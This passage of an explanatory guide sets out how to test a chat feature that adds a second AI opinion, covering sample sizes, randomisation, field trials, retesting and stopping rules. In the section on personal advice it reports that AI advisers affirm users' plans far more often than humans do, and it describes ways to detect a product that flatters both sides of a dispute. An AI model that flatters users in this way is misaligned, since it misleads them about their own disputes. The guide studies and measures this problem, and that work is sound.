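For outcomes on a rating scale, such as willingness to apologise, the formula is simpler: *n* = 15.7 / *d*². Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.15 takes about 700 people per group, slightly more than the warning-label trial had. Recording each person's view before the advice can greatly reduce this number. In the donation study, people's initial plans accounted for about 69% of the variation in their final donations. A baseline that predictive would cut the 700 to about 220, but asking people for their initial view brings back the risk that they will defend it.

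### Include people who don't ask for help

If the feature has a request button, testers should randomly choose who gets it and compare everyone in both groups, including the people who never use it. Comparing people who press the button with those who don't could mislead, because those who press it may already be more doubtful, as in the film-review experiment with the button.

A medical trial summarised by NEJM Clinician gave 44 doctors six written cases and the option of consulting GPT-4o. It randomly assigned them to two groups, one whose GPT-4o suggestions contained deliberate errors and one whose suggestions did not. About 70% of the doctors consulted it. The group with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately, and because assignment was random, a difference in which doctors ask for help is unlikely to explain the result.

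This comparison measures the effect of offering help, which is smaller than the effect of using it. If a button cuts over-reliance by 10 points among the third of people who press it and does nothing for the rest, the average falls by only 3.3 points, and the trial needs about nine times as many people as it would to detect a 10-point drop. A smaller trial can compare only people who wanted help by giving everyone the button and, after each participant's first press, randomly assigning that person to receive either second opinions or a message that none is available.

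### Test personal advice without an answer key

Testers can't count correct answers to questions such as whether a friend is overreacting to a cancelled dinner, but they can combine three other kinds of evidence.

The easiest test to run is Naveed and Fain's method of describing the same dispute from each person's side. Testers should run the complete feature, including the step that restates the question, because a neutral second model can still receive a biased summary. Testers can also recruit pairs of people who have had a real disagreement. Each person discusses it separately with the product and then rates how far they were in the right. If both become more certain that they were right, the product is probably flattering at least one of them.

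Independent raters can supply a second kind of evidence. They should read both sides of each dispute and judge each person's part in it, without knowing which product version either person used. The choice of raters matters. Maier and colleagues criticise comparisons with Reddit posts because people there tend to be argumentative. In their own study of live conversations, human advisers affirmed the other person's plans 47% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI.

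A language model can do much of the rating if people check a sample. For most of their measures, Maier and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 code every transcript and a research assistant code about 10% of them independently. They then dropped five measures on which the two agreed too little, judged by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raw agreement can be misleading. The model and the assistant agreed in 93% of cases about whether an adviser had engaged with the task, but kappa was only 0.63. Nearly all the advisers had engaged, so the two would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance.

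The third kind of evidence is what people do later. A week or two after the session, testers can ask whether participants contacted the friend, what they found out, and whether they still stand by their decision. Asking the friend for a missing fact is a better sign of success than apologizing, since an apology isn't always called for. If the friend agrees to take part, testers can check the participant's account against the friend's.

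### Run a field trial for several weeks

People may study a new warning closely on the first day and ignore it by the third week. For *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues had 47 people guess occupations from 50 short biographies, with AI suggestions. Each block of five biographies contained one wrong suggestion, so the researchers could track over-reliance as the task went on. Over-reliance generally rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, while people spent less and less time on each answer. The sample was small and one of the four groups did not follow the pattern, but the block design would also work for weekly tests of a chat product.

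In a field trial, the company randomly assigns consenting users to have the feature or not for at least several weeks. It should also run the second model for the control group, without showing them its responses. The testers can then compare only the conversations in which the models disagreed, since only there could the feature have made a difference. Both groups need to agree to the extra use of their data.

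Under the earlier assumptions, a second model contradicts a wrong first answer on 70 of every 1,000 questions. The company therefore needs about 5,000 questions per group, each from a different user, to collect 353 such cases per group. Experts would have to check only the roughly 600 questions on which the models disagreed. The company can message users the next day to ask what they decided. If one group replies more often than the other, the testers should report the difference, because the people who reply may no longer be comparable between groups.

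A long trial can also show whether people become worse at judging answers alone. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced an AI tool, and in 22.4% of those they did without the tool in the three months after. The study had no control group, so other changes may explain the drop. A chat company can test for such a decline more rigorously by giving both groups a few questions without the feature at the start and end of the trial.

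### Retest when either model changes

A trial's result applies only to the two models tested. The feature is harder to justify with a more accurate assistant, and a new second model may share more of the assistant's mistakes. Testers should therefore record the exact version of each model, along with the prompts and search settings.

Repeating the whole trial after every update would be too expensive, so the company can instead keep about 400 private questions with known answers and run both models on them each time. It can then calculate how often the first answer is wrong, how often both models give the same wrong answer, and how often the second is right when they disagree. With 400 questions, an error rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the test will detect only large changes. If any of these rates passes a limit set in advance, the company should repeat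 the trial with people.

The questions need to be replaced regularly, because a model may see published ones during training. Buser and colleagues studied an airport that replaced at least 10% of its test images every year, and they recommend replacing the easiest ones first.

### Decide in advance when to stop or launch

The company should set its launch rule before the trial starts. A reasonable rule requires the gain from fewer wrong adoptions, weighted by *k*, to exceed the loss from more rejected right answers, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference. It also requires the rise in under-reliance to stay below a fixed limit, even at the upper end of its interval.

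Suppose that in the trial with 252 people per group, two wrong answers and 18 right ones, over-reliance falls from 70% to 60% and under-reliance rises from 10% to 14%. The next table gives the approximate net benefit per 1,000 questions, measured in rejected right answers, for an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time.

| Value of *k* | Net benefit | 95% confidence interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
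| 5 | +14 | −27 to +55 | Don't launch yet |
| 20 | +164 | +33 to +295 | Launch if under-reliance is within its limit |

The same trial can therefore justify launching the feature for questions about medicine doses but not for questions about recipes. The company would need more than 4,000 people per group to settle the result at *k* = 5, so it would probably do better to improve the feature and test it again. The rise in under-reliance could be as high as 6.8 points, which is within a limit of 7 but over a limit of 6.

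Medical researchers use similar limits to test for harm. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening with almost 106,000 women. Besides counting the cancers detected, the researchers tested whether AI support led to more cancers appearing between screening rounds, a sign that the screening had missed them. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, and the confidence interval ruled out the increase that the researchers had decided would be unacceptable.

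Testers who check the results repeatedly and stop as soon as they look good are more likely to mistake chance for a real benefit. Five equally spaced checks at the 5% threshold raise the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. It is safer to plan one early check for benefit with a much stricter threshold, such as *p* < 0.001. The threshold for stopping because of harm can be looser, and someone outside the product team should decide whether to stop. A single serious case, such as a user ignoring correct emergency advice because of a second opinion, is enough reason to pause the trial and investigate.
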